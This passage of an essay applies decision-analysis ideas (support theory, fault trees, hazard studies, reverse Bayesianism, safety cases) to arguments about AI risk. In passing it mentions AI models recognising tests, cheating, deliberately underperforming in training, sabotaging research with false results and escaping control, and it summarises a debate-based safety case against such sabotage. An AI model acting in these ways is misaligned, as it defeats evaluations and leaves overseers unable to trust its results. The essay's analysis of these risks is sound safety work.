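The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

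s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out what a description includes, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking it, usually increases its support. Suppose the named faults have a support of 8 and "all other problems" has 2. The judged probability of "all other problems" is then 2/10, or 20%. If somebody unpacks it into ignition trouble, starter trouble and the rest, with supports of 2, 2 and 1, its judged probability rises to 5/13, or about 38%, although nothing about the car has changed. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, but it doesn't disappear, since the students in the car study were already estimating failures out of 100.

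*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a rival explanation. People start by giving every item on the list an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. The full tree has seven items, so the three removed branches and "all other problems" would together start with 4/7, or 57%. The shortened tree has four items, so "all other problems" would start with 25%. In five studies, this bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis. Earlier explanations, such as that named causes are easier to bring to mind, could not fully account for the results. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that knowledgeable people were less biased by a shortened fault tree but still didn't adjust enough.

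The effect of dividing up a list held up in a large replication, although that study didn't use the car. Espinosa (2025) reports in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that Ding and Feldman repeated four older studies of the effect with 603 Americans. Most results were in the same direction as the originals, but seven of the eleven effects were smaller, and two were too small to distinguish from zero.

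On either explanation, whoever writes the list influences the probabilities. Someone who divides "the AI pursues the wrong goal" into five kinds but leaves "people misuse the AI" as one will make the first danger seem more likely to most readers. A critic could reverse the effect by dividing up misuse instead. One check is to estimate the same probabilities from two different lists. If the estimates differ, the way the list was divided affected at least one of them.

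### How engineers look for omissions

Engineers search for missing cases systematically. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an accident back to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that the agency once relied on failure modes analysis and similar qualitative methods, and saw the importance of fault trees and numerical risk estimates only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The nuclear industry began using numerical estimates after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

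The two directions catch different omissions. An analysis that takes one part at a time can easily miss a single cause that disables several at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. Slovic and colleagues collected this and other examples of how experts overlook routes to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses rose.

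These examples suggest two questions to ask about a dominance argument. Could one cause bring about several of the bad results at once? Will people behave differently because they think they are safe? Asking the second question would have revealed the problem of a company growing careless after its model passes a test.

Chemical engineers use an even more mechanical method, the hazard and operability study. They take each step of a process and apply a fixed set of words to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". We can apply the same words to the claim that a company will be safe if it tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones. "Late" suggests that the harm could happen before the result is known, "less" that the test could give the model too little time or too few tools, and "no" that staff could use a model nobody has tested. The method requires no special insight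 into AI, but it works only on steps that somebody has written down.

### Are omitted cases usually bad?

In the 2004 blog post *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, hypothesized that formal estimates of how a project will turn out are always incomplete, and that incomplete estimates are generally too optimistic because most surprises are unpleasant. He also hypothesized that the errors are larger when people understand the problem less well.

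Quiggin was writing about the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003 the alternative was to let the weapons inspectors finish. The results of waiting a few months were fairly easy to describe, because the supposed threat would either grow or fade, but the results of a war were much harder to foresee. He concluded that people should avoid or postpone the option they understand less well, even if a simple calculation favours it.

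A reader, Will Ambrosini, objected that the conclusion depends on which option counts as uncertain. President Bush thought leaving Saddam Hussein alone was the uncertain option. Ambrosini also asked, "What rule of nature implies only bad stuff is more unknowable?" There is no such rule, and some of the outcomes an argument omits are good. For example, the argument that alignment research is useless if the problem is hopeless leaves out the benefit of finding out in time that it is hopeless.

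Another reader, dsquared, gave a better defence of the hypothesis. He wrote that optimism in Quiggin's sense means overestimating the benefits and underestimating the drawbacks of an action one wants to take. This version assumes only a common human failing, and it implies that a table's omissions will tend to favour the author's preferred action. An advocate of racing will tend to forget that the winner may lose control of its AI, and an advocate of a pause will tend to forget that development may advance suddenly when the pause ends. A good way to find a missing branch is therefore to give the table to somebody who prefers a different action.

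The fault-tree experiment partly supports Quiggin, since people who saw fewer causes of failure thought failure less likely. But the tree listed only failures. If someone shortened a list of ways to succeed, the same habit of overlooking what a list leaves out should make people too pessimistic. A person who has read twenty ways a superintelligence could escape, and none that people could notice and stop it, may well overestimate the danger.

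Applied to AI, Quiggin's rule seems to favour delay, because nobody has lived with a superintelligence. That is a fair argument for a pause of a few months, but a much weaker one for a decades-long ban that depends on worldwide surveillance, because nobody has lived with such surveillance either.

### Anyone can invent a branch

A missing branch isn't enough by itself to defeat an argument, because it is always possible to think of another branch. Publicity can then make the new branch look serious. In the 1970s, researchers who worked on recombinant DNA drew attention to the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. According to an account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the scarier scenarios then got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Talking about an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely regardless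 of the evidence.

Two papers on logic disagree about what an added branch proves. Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, consider an argument that Sweden and Finland could either remain vulnerable to Russia or join NATO, and that since they cannot remain vulnerable, they could join NATO. The argument is valid in form. Conces and Walters call it the "given" argument and compare it with the "real" one, which adds a third option of rewriting the two countries' 2014 joint defence plan so that an attack on one counts as an attack on both. With that option included, the conclusion no longer follows. They infer that a false dilemma is a formal fallacy, which is a fault in an argument's structure.

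An "either … or" statement is true as long as one of its options is true, however many others it leaves out. The usual account, that the argument fails because its "either … or" premise is false, is therefore unsatisfactory. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so the original premise came true although its list of options was incomplete.

Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that this method can "prove" any argument to be a formal fallacy. Her example is in symbols, but in words it is roughly this: if it snows or floods, the school closes; it is snowing or flooding; so the school is closed. This argument is valid. If we change the second premise to "it is snowing, flooding or sunny", the conclusion no longer follows, but that only shows that the changed argument is invalid.

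Tomić also distinguishes refuting an argument from defeating it. Refuting it means showing that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, while defeating it means adding information that gives us a reason not to act on it, even though the reasoning was valid. Most objections to dominance arguments about AI are defeats in this sense.

An added option doesn't always change the conclusion. If someone can choose between two courses of therapy, and either would make her feel better, we can conclude that she will feel better whichever she chooses. Adding an exercise programme doesn't change that conclusion if exercise would also make her feel better. Adding heavy drinking would break the argument, but only because of what drinking does to people. Tomić is right that we can't tell from the form of an argument whether a new branch matters. In Savage's example, the Independent mattered only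 because of the motorway.

### Which branches deserve a place

A missing branch matters only if the recommended act does worse in it than some alternative. The branch also needs a mechanism, some evidence and enough weight.

A mechanism is an account of how the world could come to be as the missing branch describes. The objection that a model may do harm during a test has a mechanism, because an ordinary configuration mistake could lead to that harm. The "perverse master" objection to Pascal's wager has none, because nothing explains why there should be a god who punishes betting on God rather than one who rewards it. If the stakes were finite and the two gods were equally likely, they would cancel out. A mechanism breaks this symmetry. For example, a mistake in a test network can let a model attack a stranger's computer, and no equally likely mistake would do the stranger as much good.

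The four incidents that Anthropic found are evidence for the testing objection. But demanding evidence can be too strict for new dangers, as mad cow disease showed. Then we have to rely on the mechanism and on evidence about similar things. The nearest evidence for an indifferent superintelligence is the way today's models cheat.

Finally, the branch's probability must exceed the break-even probability, which can be very low when the stakes are high. People judge such small probabilities poorly. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were.

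| Odds people gave that they were right | How often they should have been right | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | Nearly always | 90% |

When people answering quiz questions put the odds that they were right at 1,000 to 1, they were wrong about one time in five. A second group, which first heard a lecture on probability, was still wrong 16% of the time at those odds. Error rates on quiz questions don't carry over to forecasts about AI, but somebody who dismisses a branch because its probability is below 0.1% needs a better reason than feeling certain.

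Several omitted branches can also matter together even if none of them matters alone. Suppose an act gains 1 in every listed branch and loses 99 in any omitted one, so it breaks even when the omitted branches have a total probability of 1%. A critic points out twelve omitted branches that don't overlap, each with a probability of 0.2%. Each one is well below the threshold, but their combined probability is 2.4%, so the act's expected value is 0.976 × 1 − 0.024 × 99, or about −1.4.

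### Leaving room for something else

No search will find every possibility. The obvious remedy is to add a column headed "something else". Decision theorists study a related problem called awareness growth, in which a person learns of a possibility she had never considered.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism, in 2013. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning rules out possibilities and shares their probability among the rest. Under reverse Bayesianism, a new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, and the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose Savage's businessman gave the Democrat a 60% chance and the Republican 40%. If he then hears about the Independent and gives her 10%, the Democrat should drop to 54% and the Republican to 36%, which is still a ratio of three to two.

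The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. If the Independent would take most of her votes from the Democrat, the businessman might reasonably say 50%, 40% and 10%. Similarly, someone who has never considered that an AI model might recognise a test will take a pass as good evidence that the model is harmless. Once she considers it, she should change the ratio between her probabilities for "harmless" and "dangerous", because the pass is now weaker evidence for "harmless".

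Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who suspect there are things they haven't thought of. For them, filling in the column is the harder job. Past experience can sometimes supply its probability, although we have no such experience with superintelligence. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, so an engineer can use that figure without being able to list every cause. They also report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, although many of those surprises will be harmless.

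The values in the column are harder still to estimate, since nobody can say how good or bad an unknown result would be. Entering an enormous loss doesn't help, because the unknown result could be just as bad for someone who does nothing. It is more useful to compare how well people could cope with a surprise after each act, and they can usually cope better after an act they can undo. Dsquared made this point about war, which a country can start later but can't undo, and it applies equally to publishing a model's weights. A "something else" column is therefore more useful as a reason to favour choices that keep options open than as a way to calculate a number.

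### Writing the objections down

In several dangerous industries, a company has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case also lists the objections its writers considered, which safety engineers call defeaters, and replies to each. A critic can then see which branches the writers thought of and why they dismissed them.

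In 2025, Marie Buhl and three colleagues published a sketch of a safety case for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company would train the AI through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers. The case rests on four main claims: that the AI has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the AI won't become much less honest once it is in use, and that the work can tolerate some mistakes.

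Anyone who thinks a case is missing can say which of these claims it would undermine. A model that deliberately did badly in training would undermine the first, and a single false result that could do irreparable damage would undermine the fourth. Buhl and her colleagues describe research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was convincing.

A written safety case can have the same effect as the shortened fault tree, because a reader who sees a tidy list of claims may stop looking for others. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe anyway. He recommended calling such documents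 "risk cases".
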